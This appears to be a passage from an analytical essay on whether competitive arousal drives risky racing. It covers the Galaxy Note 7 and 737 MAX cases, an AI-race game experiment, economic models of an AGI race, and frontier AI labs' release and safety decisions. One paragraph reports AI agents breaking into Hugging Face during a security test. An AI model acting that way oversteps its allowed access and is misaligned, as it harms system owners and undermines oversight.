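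A larger study, *Acquisition experience and the winner's curse in corporate acquisitions* (Arroyabe and Hussinger, 2023), found no robust evidence that winning bidders did worse than losing bidders. It covered 4,646 US acquisitions from 1980 to 2020, of which 303 were contested, and measured later performance mainly by the ratio of a company's market value to its book value rather than by share returns.

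Buyers paid more in contested acquisitions, even when they had made acquisitions before. But experienced buyers also performed better afterwards. They may have paid more because they were better at choosing targets or combining two companies, so experience may have helped them even when they paid a high price in a contest.

### The Galaxy Note 7 and the iPhone

A company competing with a rival may shorten testing to release a product sooner. Samsung announced its Galaxy Note 7 phone on 2 August 2016, five weeks before Apple announced the iPhone 7. Samsung recalled 2.5 million of the phones in September after some of their batteries caught fire. Some of the replacements also caught fire, and Samsung ended production in October.

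That September, Bloomberg reported that Samsung's managers had heard the new iPhone would be unexciting, had brought their own launch forward to take advantage, and had pressed suppliers to meet tighter deadlines. Bloomberg's sources were unnamed, and Samsung responded that it launches products when they are ready.

Samsung announced the Note 7 eleven days earlier in the year than its predecessor, the Note 5, but put it on sale only about two days earlier. The schedule may still have been tighter than these small changes in the public dates suggest, because the Note 7 had more new features and a larger battery.

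In January 2017 Samsung published the results of its investigation, which included work by three outside testing companies. The investigators found different faults in batteries from two suppliers. One supplier's battery casing left too little room for the electrodes, and the other's batteries had rough welds that could pierce the insulation. These findings explain the fires, but not why Samsung chose its launch date.

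They also don't show that a few more weeks would have prevented the fires. When Samsung announced the first recall, it knew of 35 cases among 2.5 million phones, or about one in 70,000. Testing a few hundred more phones could easily have missed a fault that rare, although a closer inspection of the batteries might have found it.

The Wall Street Journal reported that the second supplier's problems arose when it quickly increased production for the replacement phones. If so, part of the damage came from rushing the recall rather than from rushing to beat Apple.

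This record does not show whether Samsung's managers were excited. Launching a phone when the competing one looks weak is ordinary marketing, and a calm manager could also have underestimated the risk.

### The 737 MAX and the A320neo

Boeing's case is better documented because Congress investigated it. In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, an existing aircraft with new engines that were expected to improve fuel efficiency by up to 15%. The next month James Albaugh, the head of Boeing's commercial aircraft business, told employees that he didn't expect Boeing to put new engines on the 737, because he saw no compelling business case for it and favoured a new aircraft. By the end of August 2011, Boeing had launched the 737 MAX, a 737 with new engines.

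The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than a decade, warned Boeing that it was about to order hundreds of planes from Airbus. In July 2011, American ordered 260 planes from Airbus and promised to buy 100 of Boeing's re-engined 737s.

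Albaugh's remarks in January are a rare record of what a company preferred before its rival forced a decision. But Boeing then learned that it could lose a major customer. One analyst estimated that new engines would cost about $3 billion to develop, compared with $10 billion for a new aircraft. Boeing therefore had good reasons to change its mind, much as an oil company may raise its bidding limit after seeing other companies bid.

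The evidence about the executives' feelings is weaker. The committee's report says that the call from American's chief executive "reportedly rattled" them, citing the New York Times. It also says that the cost and time of building a new aircraft made them anxious about losing to Airbus, without citing anyone who said so. The committee interviewed two former leaders of the MAX programme, but both took up the post after the call, in August 2011 and April 2013.

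The evidence of schedule pressure is stronger. Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* quotes the House committee report's finding that everyone working on the programme could see this pressure. Democratic staff wrote the report, and the committee's Republicans called it partisan.

Boeing also had a financial incentive to avoid extra pilot training. Under a 2011 contract, it had to cut the price of each MAX sold to Southwest Airlines by at least $1 million if regulators required pilots moving from the previous 737 to train in a simulator. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on another 191 planes, so the clause could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million.

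Training mattered more because of MCAS, new software that could push the aircraft's nose down. Readings from a faulty sensor repeatedly activated MCAS in crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people. A Boeing test pilot had encountered unintended activation in a simulator in November 2012. He took more than ten seconds to respond, while federal guidance allows four, and described the result as catastrophic.

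The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the MAX in March 2017, more than four years after the simulator result, so a lack of time can't fully explain why Boeing didn't act on it. The incentive to avoid simulator training could have influenced Boeing's decisions throughout those years, whether or not anyone felt competitive arousal.

Boeing was under financial pressure as well as competitive pressure from Airbus. It was reportedly losing tens of millions of dollars on each 787, its other main commercial aircraft, and needed a profitable product. The committee also blamed faulty engineering assumptions, a lack of openness by management and poor oversight by the FAA.

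### What case reports leave out

Rushing will look more dangerous than it is if people remember only the rushed products that failed. Congress investigated the 737 MAX because two had crashed. Airbus had also put new engines on an existing aircraft, the A320, to compete for the same customers, but Congress had no similar reason to examine the A320neo. Samsung had also moved the Note 5's launch from the usual September to August 2015, ahead of that year's iPhone, without a similar crisis.

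Studying only failed launches can make rushing seem harmful when it isn't. If companies rush nine out of ten launches, about nine out of ten failures will follow a rushed launch even if rushing has no effect. To estimate the danger, researchers need to compare the failure rates of rushed and unhurried launches, which requires counting successes too.

Hindsight also changes how people read the records. Engineers on any large aircraft programme raise many concerns, and nobody publishes the ones their colleagues were right to dismiss. In June 2016 a Boeing engineer asked whether repeated MCAS activation was a safety issue, and a colleague replied that he did not think so. The exchange looks like a missed warning to people who read it after the crashes.

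A better study would list launches before their outcomes were known, record which companies moved their dates in response to a competitor, and compare failure rates. This could show whether rushing to beat a competitor raises the risk of failure. To test whether arousal makes executives accept more risk, researchers would also need to record how much risk the executives considered acceptable beforehand and measure their arousal when they made the decision.

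## Experiments and models of an AI race

Experiments let researchers set the level of danger and record each choice before its outcome is known, whereas case reports are usually written after a disaster. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports such an experiment, a game about companies racing to develop a technology.

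### A race between strangers

The researchers recruited 471 people online and matched them in pairs. Of these people, 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 338. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules.

In each round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. A safe choice moved a player's company forward one step, and an unsafe choice moved it one and a half. If both chose safe, each earned 1 point, and if both chose unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. An unsafe choice therefore earned a player 1.4 points more in that round than a safe one, whatever the other player chose.

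The race lasted at least five rounds. After the fifth and every later round, it had a 20% chance of ending, so the average length was nine rounds. The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

A player who won or tied could also suffer a setback that wiped out all their earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which that player had chosen unsafe. With a maximum risk of 60%, a winner who had chosen unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing all their earnings. The loser of the race did not face this risk.

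The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The table shows the average points for players who make the same choice in every round, followed by how often participants chose the unsafe option from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe | Unsafe choices observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 64.0% |
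| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 56.4% |

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but found no difference. People's attitudes to risk, measured beforehand by a choice between six gambles, did not predict their behaviour in the race.

The researchers added the 10% group after seeing the first results. Its members chose the unsafe option more often, but this comparison is weak because the groups took part on different dates and drew different mixes of people. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group, 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group. The difference in unsafe choices was not statistically significant in a model that adjusted for nationality and other characteristics.

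### Responses to the opponent and to falling behind

The researchers also found two patterns they had not planned to test. The odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had made one in the previous round, and people who began with an unsafe choice were more likely to make unsafe choices later.

The link with the opponent's behaviour was weaker and only marginally significant for people who had just chosen safe themselves (p = .057) when the statistical model allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout the race.

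People chose the unsafe option more often when behind and less often when ahead. This pattern was clearest after rounds where both players had chosen the safe option, but even then it was statistically significant in only one of the two main models (p = .048 and p = .113). After rounds where both had chosen the unsafe option, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. The paper's title therefore overstates its evidence.

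A calm player would also have good reasons to behave this way. Someone too far behind to catch up gains 1.4 points from each unsafe choice and risks nothing, because only winners suffer setbacks. Copying the opponent can also make sense. At a maximum risk of 60%, always choosing unsafe earns more than always choosing safe if the opponent plays unsafe, but less if the opponent plays safe.

The study varied risk and kept the competition the same. Every participant faced an anonymous opponent, with two minutes for each decision and no audience. The study did not record heart rate or skin conductance, and the exit survey asked participants to explain their choices, not how they felt. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest that fear of falling behind may encourage unsafe development, but they did not measure fear.

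The similar behaviour at 60% and 90% is harder to explain by calm calculation. Suppose a player must choose one course for the whole race. At 60%, unsafe is the better choice if she thinks there is at least a 32% chance that her opponent will always choose unsafe. At 90%, she would need to think that chance is at least about 97%.

Excitement could have made people ignore that difference, but so could confusion or a lack of interest in a £2 prize. Participants could also change their choice every round, which made the best plan harder to work out. The researchers built a model in which players imitate more successful strategies, and it matched the data best when earnings had only a weak influence on which strategies spread.

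In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game. Models that chose the unsafe option about equally often sometimes responded quite differently to their opponents and to falling behind. Some recalled the rules well but were poor at tracking the score or calculating payoffs. Human players may have similar difficulties, so passing a test on the rules doesn't show that someone understood the payoffs of their choices.

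### How calm firms can end up racing

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) explains unsafe racing without appealing to emotion. In its economic model, firms compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely.

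According to a summary by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), the starting assumptions are that firms see enormous value in being first and that AGI developed unsafely could cause a catastrophe that harms all of them.

In the model, more firms mean more speed and less safety. One reason is that speeding up raises a firm's chance of winning by a larger proportion when it has more rivals. Suppose each firm's chance equals its share of the industry's total speed. If one of two equally fast firms doubles its speed, its chance rises from 50% to 67%, an increase of a third. If one of ten does so, its chance rises from 10% to 18%, an increase of more than four fifths. A firm's own safety work also matters less when another firm will probably build AGI first.

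The model also has a critical market size above which firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. A simplified two-firm example shows how this can happen.

Suppose firms A and B are each worth $300 billion, and whichever builds AGI first gains another $100 billion. A careful firm never causes a catastrophe. A fast firm that builds AGI first has a 20% chance of causing one, which would destroy both firms. If one firm is fast and the other careful, the fast one wins 90% of the time. If both are fast or both are careful, each has a 50% chance of winning. The table shows the average change in A's value.

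| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | +$50 billion | −$44 billion |
| A is fast | +$18 billion | −$20 billion |

When both are fast, A has a 20% chance of losing $300 billion and a 40% chance of gaining $100 billion, for an average loss of $20 billion. If A alone becomes careful, the chance of catastrophe falls only to 18%, while A's chance of winning falls to 10%, so its average loss grows to $44 billion.

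Leaving the race would be even worse for A if B carried on at the same speed. A would still face a 20% chance of destruction, and so an average loss of $60 billion, but would have no chance of winning the prize. Dziuda gives the same reason for racing at a loss. A catastrophe would hurt firms whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win.

Both firms can understand all of this, stay calm and still go fast. Neither is taking an excessive risk by the standard of its own goals, given what the other is doing. But together they give up an average gain of $50 billion each, and a catastrophe could also harm people outside the two firms.

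The same reasoning could explain why an AI executive might warn of disaster and ask for regulation while continuing to invest. Rules that bind every firm would let the executive slow down without falling behind.

### When a commitment to go slower helps

In the example, the firms could also settle on being careful. If A could prove that it had slowed down, B would do better to slow down too, gaining $50 billion on average instead of $18 billion. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues likewise find that a firm can sometimes benefit from credibly committing to go slower, because its competitors slow down in response.

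The commitment would backfire if each firm had less to lose. Suppose each is worth $100 billion instead of $300 billion, and nothing else changes. If A is careful, B now gains $54 billion on average by going fast but only $50 billion by being careful, so it goes fast. A then loses $8 billion on average, when it would have gained $20 billion by going fast too. With these odds, a commitment works only if each firm is worth more than about $122 billion.

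Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is more doubtful about the benefit of one lab slowing down alone. When one simulated lab slows down, its rivals slow down only partially, so the industry gets much less of the safety benefit than it would from a rule that bound every lab. In the simulation, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, compared with 69 months under a common rule.

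The 18-month figure is an assumption from a published scenario. Gan set the strength of competition in the model high enough to make the labs race at that speed. If executives also rushed because they badly wanted to beat a rival, in the model the commercial prize would account for that extra speed too.

Economists disagree about whether the threat of a worse catastrophe would slow a race. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025), the threat does not slow it, because both players suffer the same loss whichever of them causes it, so the loss cancels out when a player decides whether to move first. Tan contrasts this with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint is stable once the loss from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of being first.

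The two-firm example shows how both conclusions can make sense. If B is fast, A faces almost the same danger whether it is fast (20%) or careful (18%), so A should stay fast unless each firm is worth more than $1.5 trillion. If B is careful, A can remove the danger by being careful too, and it has more reason to do so if the catastrophe would be worse. Tan treats the rival's acceleration as given, while Abraham, Kavner and Moon consider firms that have not yet started racing.

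*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-maximising firms that can watch each other and speed up or pause at any time. When the risk of disaster is low, they race. When it is high, they can restrain each other, partly because each knows that speeding up could restart the race. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress, because a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival responds.

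These models show that dangerous racing does not require arousal, but they can't show that real firms race for the reasons in the models. Their conclusions depend on assumed prizes and risks, and excited executives could also make the choices the models predict.

### Role-playing the race

*Intelligence Rising* is a role-playing exercise in which people act as political leaders, technology executives and their advisers. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that four teams typically take part, representing governments such as China and the United States and companies such as OpenAI or DeepSeek. They play with cards and dice for four to five hours.

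*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of facilitators who oversaw 43 games in four years. Axios quotes its finding that a race usually develops between the companies, which emphasise safety to governments but often give it a lower priority internally. In the games, governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader.

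The exercises had no control group, such as teams playing the same game without a competitor. According to *Intelligence Rising*, by the Cambridge research centre CSER, the workshop lets decision-makers experience the tensions of a highly competitive environment, so it is unsurprising that races break out. Players may also act ruthlessly because the role seems to call for it and nobody gets hurt.

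The findings rest on the judgment of people who ran the games, so they are more useful for identifying possibilities than for estimating how often something would happen. One possibility worth testing is that competition makes executives tell governments one thing and do another. The race experiment could not have shown this because its players had no government to answer to.

Role-playing brings people face to face for hours, which may be more exciting than clicking buttons against an anonymous opponent. Gruetzemacher told Axios that players were more engaged in person, while those online tended to lose interest or answer emails. The organisers could test whether the setting changes both arousal and risk-taking by randomly assigning groups to play in person or online and recording their heart rates.

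### The missing experiment

None of these studies changes how arousing the race is while keeping the rewards the same. An experiment could do this by varying the opponent, the deadline and the audience independently and randomly assigning people to the eight resulting combinations.

| What varies | Calmer version | More arousing version |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent | A named stranger | A named rival the participant has often competed against closely |
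| Deadline | A clock that shows whole seconds | A clock that allows the same time but shows hundredths of a second |
| Audience | Choices stay private | Colleagues watch each choice |

A new experiment should set the payoffs so that safe development earns slightly more on average, whatever the opponent does. An unsafe choice would then cost money, whereas in the existing experiment it was often profitable. Setbacks should also be as likely for losers as for winners, so that players who fall behind can't gamble without risking a setback.

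People might expect a rival to be more reckless than a stranger. To keep this expectation from affecting the results, researchers could have opponents make their choices in advance for a fixed payment. They would then truthfully tell each participant how often the opponent had chosen the unsafe option, and match these rates between rivals and strangers. The fixed payment would also stop anyone from choosing the unsafe option just to reduce a rival's earnings.

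A day before the race, participants would write down what they planned to do and how much risk they would accept. The researchers would record heart rate and skin conductance just before each choice, because a risky choice can itself be exciting. The day after the race, before learning whether they had suffered a setback, participants would say whether they stood by their decisions. If the more arousing conditions led people to exceed the risk they had accepted and then regret it, that would be good evidence of excessive risk-taking.

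If people took extra risks against rivals, arousal would not necessarily be the cause, since a rival may also make winning seem more important. To test this, all participants could take a break of the same length before their final choice, with half resting and half doing light exercise to keep their heart rates up. If only those who rested returned to their original plans, arousal would be the likely cause. If both groups kept taking extra risks against rivals, the better explanation would be a desire to beat the rival that lasts after people calm down.

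The experiment would need about 290 people to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference of a third of a standard deviation between rivals and strangers. But Malhotra found that competition and time pressure mattered most in combination. Testing whether a tight deadline increases the effect of a rival by that same amount would take about 1,150 people.

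## Release decisions by AI company leaders

In late 2022, people at OpenAI heard that a competitor, Anthropic, was working on a chatbot. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, immediately told employees to speed up work on one of their own, and two weeks later the company released ChatGPT. Reuters' *OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) attributes this account to four people familiar with the matter.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had left OpenAI two years earlier because he no longer trusted its leaders. The episode therefore combines a personal rival with a short deadline, both of which are supposed to produce competitive arousal. But it doesn't show that Altman took a risk he would have rejected when calm. OpenAI had finished training a suitable language model earlier that year, so the two-week deadline was less reckless than it sounds.

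Anthropic had an early version of its chatbot, Claude, by the summer of 2022. The company has said it held Claude back partly to avoid starting a race. If Reuters' sources are right, news of the work made OpenAI hurry anyway.

### Launches timed against a competitor

Several later announcements by OpenAI came shortly before or after a competitor's.

| Date | Competitor's move | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
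| May 2024 | Google was about to hold its developer conference | Announced GPT-4o the day before |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek released R1 | Promised to bring some releases forward |
| November 2025 | Google released Gemini 3 Pro | Declared a "code red", then released GPT-5.2 on 11 December |
| 5 February 2026 | Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 | Released GPT-5.3-Codex within minutes |
| April 2026 | Anthropic released a new model | Released GPT-5.5 a week later |
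| 1 June 2026 | Anthropic announced that it had filed to go public | Announced its own filing a week later |
| 22 September 2026 | Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 | Released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the same day |

Altman came closest to describing his own excitement in January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap model that performed about as well as one of OpenAI's best. He wrote that it was "legit invigorating to have a new competitor" and that OpenAI would "pull up some releases" (The Hill, *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model 'impressive'*). But he was writing in public while technology shares were falling, so he had good reason to sound confident. He also wrote that OpenAI would mostly continue with its research plans (Business Standard, *DeepSeek's AI model impresses, but OpenAI's Sam Altman promises better*).

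Four days after that post, OpenAI released a model called o3-mini. Altman had said on 17 January, before R1 came out, that o3-mini would be ready in a couple of weeks, so the timing doesn't show that the release was a response to DeepSeek.

The "code red" that Altman declared in December 2025 is harder to interpret. He announced it in an internal memo after Google released Gemini 3 Pro. Google had declared its own code red over ChatGPT three years earlier (Goldman, 2025). OpenAI released GPT-5.2 about ten days after the memo and less than a month after its previous model.

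Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that the code red had helped with the release but was not why the model came out that week. *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025) reports that some customers had been testing the model for several weeks, so OpenAI had probably finished it before the memo. Press reports before the launch said that OpenAI had moved it up from later in December because of competition. Both accounts could be true, since OpenAI could have finished the model in November and still launched it two weeks earlier than planned.

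Simo described a code red as a way to move staff and computing power to one priority, in this case ChatGPT. A calm manager who was losing customers might do the same. Altman later judged that Gemini 3 had affected ChatGPT less than he had feared, according to Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT*. Alarm may have led him to exaggerate the threat, or he may have had better data by then.

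Some launches will fall close together by chance. If OpenAI and Anthropic each made 12 announcements a year, on random days out of 250 working days, OpenAI would announce something in the five working days after about 22% of Anthropic's announcements. Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 appeared one week after Anthropic's latest model, but that gap is weak evidence that OpenAI was responding.

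Same-day launches are less likely to be coincidences. Under the same assumptions, at least one would happen by chance in 45% of years, and two or more in 11%. The February launches were minutes apart (Ropek, 2026, *OpenAI launches new agentic coding model*). *OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex drops as Anthropic upgrades Claude* describes OpenAI's announcement as timed to coincide with Anthropic's, in a week when both companies were preparing Super Bowl advertisements and their executives were trading insults.

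Launching a product at the same time as a competitor is mostly a way to get attention. The timing makes the product more dangerous only if the company skips a step to meet the date.

### Shortened testing

The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that OpenAI's executives wanted to announce GPT-4o, a model that could hold spoken conversations, before Google's developer conference. Safety staff had nine days to test it and worked 20-hour days without time to double-check the results. This launch fits the theory better than the others do because it involved a named competitor, a fixed date and less checking.

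According to the Journal's sources, a later analysis found that GPT-4o was more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed. OpenAI's published assessment rated the risk from persuasion as medium, which its rules permitted. The sources describe a rushed process, but it is unclear whether OpenAI would have decided differently with another month.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, based on interviews with eight people, that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. Some testers had less than a week to examine the o3 model, compared with six months for GPT-4 two years earlier. The eight people blamed pressure to release models quickly. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly by automating it.

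If OpenAI did accept more risk, it seems to have done so over many releases, which looks more like a policy than a burst of excitement. A company can calmly decide to test less because it loses customers with each week of delay, and that decision may still be bad for everyone else.

### The race to go public

OpenAI and Anthropic also competed to sell shares to the public first. In May 2026, many advisers still expected OpenAI to take the first formal step, according to Reuters. Anthropic instead announced on 1 June that it had filed confidentially with US regulators, and OpenAI announced its own filing a week later.

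A company can't prepare such a filing in a week, so OpenAI must have been nearly ready, but it could decide quickly when to announce the filing.

Anthropic and OpenAI each had sound financial reasons to go public first. Anthropic counts everything customers pay as revenue, including money it passes on to partners such as Amazon, while OpenAI subtracts its partner Microsoft's share. Gil Luria, an analyst, told Reuters that the first company to list could set the standard for how investors read such accounts. If investors value a company at ten times its revenue, every extra $1 billion of reported revenue adds $10 billion to its value, so the companies would have reason to compete over the standard even without any personal feelings.

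Other details suggest that the contest mattered for its own sake. Executives at both companies pressed their advisers for news of the other company's plans, and some banks had to separate the teams working for each company. Each company also hoped that listing first would establish its chief executive as the leading voice of AI. That status might bring in business, but someone might also want it just to keep it from a rival.

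### How well the conditions fit

Altman and Amodei have nearly all the characteristics that research on sport associates with rivalry. These characteristics also give them ordinary reasons to hurry, apart from any rivalry.

| Cause of rivalry or arousal | Evidence about Altman and Amodei | Reason to hurry without arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Both sell chatbots and coding tools to the same businesses | Similar products make it easier to lose customers |
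| Close contests | Their companies' models are closely matched | A short delay can cost the lead |
| Repeated contests | They released competing models in February, April and September 2026 | Experience makes the other side's next launch easier to predict |
| Personal history | Amodei worked at OpenAI and left in anger | Each may think the other would misuse a lead |
| Deadlines | Conferences and plans to go public | Missing a date can cost money |
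| Audience | Journalists, investors and users compare every release | Attention brings in customers |

Altman and Amodei's personal history goes back to at least 2017. The journalist Kevin Roose interviewed more than 150 people about Amodei's departure for an article in The Atlantic. A Chinese summary, 龙's *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, recounts an early dispute over a plan to auction rights to future AGI to governments, which appalled Amodei. OpenAI says it never considered selling AGI to any country. Amodei later kept notes of times he thought Altman had misled him. People who know both men told Roose that they still despise each other.

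Keach Hagey, Altman's biographer, found plenty of evidence that safety concerns contributed to the split, but she also found personal slights and power struggles, especially between Amodei and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman (summarised in The Decoder). Murgia (2026), in *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, blames the split for a race towards ever more powerful models.

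But OpenAI also sped up releases, or promised to, in response to Google and DeepSeek, although Altman has no similar quarrel with their leaders. A serious competitor may therefore be enough to make a company hurry, even without a personal quarrel.

Personal dislike could also increase risk without arousal, by changing what each leader believes about the other. In *How to think about the AI gods*, VandeHei (2026) summarises Roose's view that Amodei thinks he must get there before reckless people do, and adds that "the reckless" may mean China or Altman.

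Suppose a leader thinks her company has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins the race, and her rival's company has a 30% chance if it wins. If she works carefully, the two companies are equally likely to win, and the overall risk is 20%. Rushing raises her company's risk to 15% but also raises its chance of winning to 80%. By her estimate, the overall risk then falls to 18%, so rushing looks like the responsible choice.

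If a leader overestimates the risk from her rival, which is really 10%, the same as her own, rushing increases the overall risk from 10% to 14%. If the rival makes the same mistake about her and both rush, the overall risk reaches 15%. Both leaders could reason this way calmly for years, so to test properly for arousal, researchers would need to ask leaders how dangerous they think their competitors are.

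### Differences from the laboratory

Release decisions take far longer than laboratory auctions. OpenAI's code red began in early December 2025, and Altman expected to end it in January, so any effect of arousal would have to occur in particular meetings during those weeks.

A release also involves engineers, testers, lawyers and finance staff, and those who feel less strongly about the competitor can object. Reuters reports that the desire to beat Anthropic has caused tension within OpenAI, including a clash between Altman and his chief financial officer.

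However, rivalry can also affect a large organisation. The same Reuters article describes OpenAI employees demoralised by Anthropic's growth, and a memo in which OpenAI's revenue chief told staff that Anthropic's figures were inflated. If a whole company sees another as its rival, adding more employees to a meeting may strengthen the desire to win.

AI companies also have commercial reasons to release models quickly. They compete for customers who may spend millions and for investors who compare them directly. In September 2026 they were also in a price war, in which OpenAI halved some of its prices, according to *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026). Researchers would expect fast releases under this pressure even if the companies' leaders had never met.

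Business experience may not make these leaders any calmer than students, since executives escalated about as much as students in the dollar auction.

### Delays and restricted releases

AI companies have also slowed down when a competitor gave them a reason to hurry. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed, for the second time in four weeks, an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run. Altman wanted more safety tests because the company could not take the model back after releasing it. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch*, the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced its Kimi K2 model the same week.

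In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its most powerful model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. Axios' *We've been warned* (2026) listed a developer's decision to withhold such a model among the main AI events of the previous 60 days. Anthropic gave selected organisations access, so it kept some of the commercial benefit but gave up the attention and sales of a public launch.

OpenAI's decisions in the summer of 2026 are stronger counter-evidence. In July, some of its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. OpenAI also found that Astra, an unreleased model that was not involved in the break-in, might be able to attack well-protected computer systems without detailed human guidance. This ability counted as a "Critical" risk under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, safety rules it first published in 2023. The framework required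 OpenAI to slow Astra's development until the company had adequate safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI paused the training of new models for two weeks. It released Astra in early September but gave only a small group of testers access to the model's strongest hacking abilities, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Altman told an interviewer for Sources' *Sam Altman on OpenAI's next model and the AI backlash* that safety mattered more than "any company's momentum".

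OpenAI appears to have kept a limit that nobody could enforce, whereas most people who set themselves a limit in the largest dollar auction experiment exceeded it. At the time, Anthropic was ahead in AI coding and reporting higher annualised revenue, according to ThePrint, and OpenAI was preparing to go public. A leader carried away by the wish to beat Anthropic would have found good excuses to continue.

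Keeping to a rule only partly explains the delay, though. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI had paused everything after the break-in and then taken extra time to make Astra safe. Fortune (2026) also reported that the company said on another occasion that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the break-in. An embarrassing accident can make people cautious regardless of any rules they wrote beforehand. The delay also lasted only weeks, so OpenAI may have given up fairly little by keeping to the limit.

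Anthropic did not follow, and said in August that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it used the safeguards described in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that this could put the two companies on different release schedules just as both prepared to sell shares. Anthropic may have had better safeguards or less dangerous models, so its decision is not evidence that rivalry made it reckless.

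In late September OpenAI held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. OpenAI's own researchers had raised the security concerns, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). The delay is consistent with the idea that involving more people in a decision protects a company from a leader's excitement.

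### Calls to slow down and competition over safety

In mid-September 2026, Amodei published an essay arguing that companies should slow the development of their most powerful models so that safety work could catch up. Altman publicly supported him, despite their feud. Umoh pointed out in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* that Amodei's proposed limits depended on the whole industry slowing down, not on Anthropic acting alone.

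On 22 September, the two companies released competing AI models within hours of each other. Neither was a major step up in capabilities, so the releases did not directly contradict a plan to slow the release of the most advanced models, although they look hypocritical. The economic models of an AI race also predict that calm companies would want everyone to slow down but refuse to do so alone.

Rivals can also compete on safety. Anthropic advertised Opus 5.5 as having passed its most rigorous alignment tests so far, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. If customers, staff and regulators prefer the safer company, a leader who badly wants to beat a rival may test more. This is consistent with research finding that rivals care more about winning, since what counts as winning can vary.

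Companies can compete more easily over safety work that outsiders can see. A company gains more from publishing a long report or announcing a delay than from quietly fixing a problem nobody knew about. If two companies compete on both safety and speed, a strong desire to win could increase their effort on both without showing which they would prioritize when the two conflict.

### Rules that depend on competitors

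Some companies' safety rules take competitors' behavior into account. In April 2025 OpenAI added a provision to its Preparedness Framework that allows it to reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed and judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the reduction and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

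Suppose 100 criminals want help with an attack and 90 of them can get it from a competitor's unprotected model. OpenAI's safeguards can stop at most ten of them and may inconvenience every honest customer. A calm person could therefore conclude that weaker safeguards are acceptable.

The people who apply the provision may be less calm than those who wrote it, because they would have to judge what counts as a meaningful increase in risk just after a competitor had launched a powerful product. Someone who wanted to catch up could easily decide that ten more criminals made little difference. The provision is evidence of strategy, but competitive arousal could still influence how OpenAI applies it.

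In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause training if its models became more capable than it could safely manage. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that such commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. According to Time, the new policy still provides for a delay if Anthropic's leaders believe both that the company is ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

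Anthropic's policy change is poor evidence of competitive arousal, although it resembles a bidder raising her limit because the other side will not stop. The bidders in experiments broke their limits within minutes, whereas Anthropic rewrote its policy and published reasons that others could criticise. Those reasons match the economic models in which one company's slowing down helps only if its competitors slow down too.

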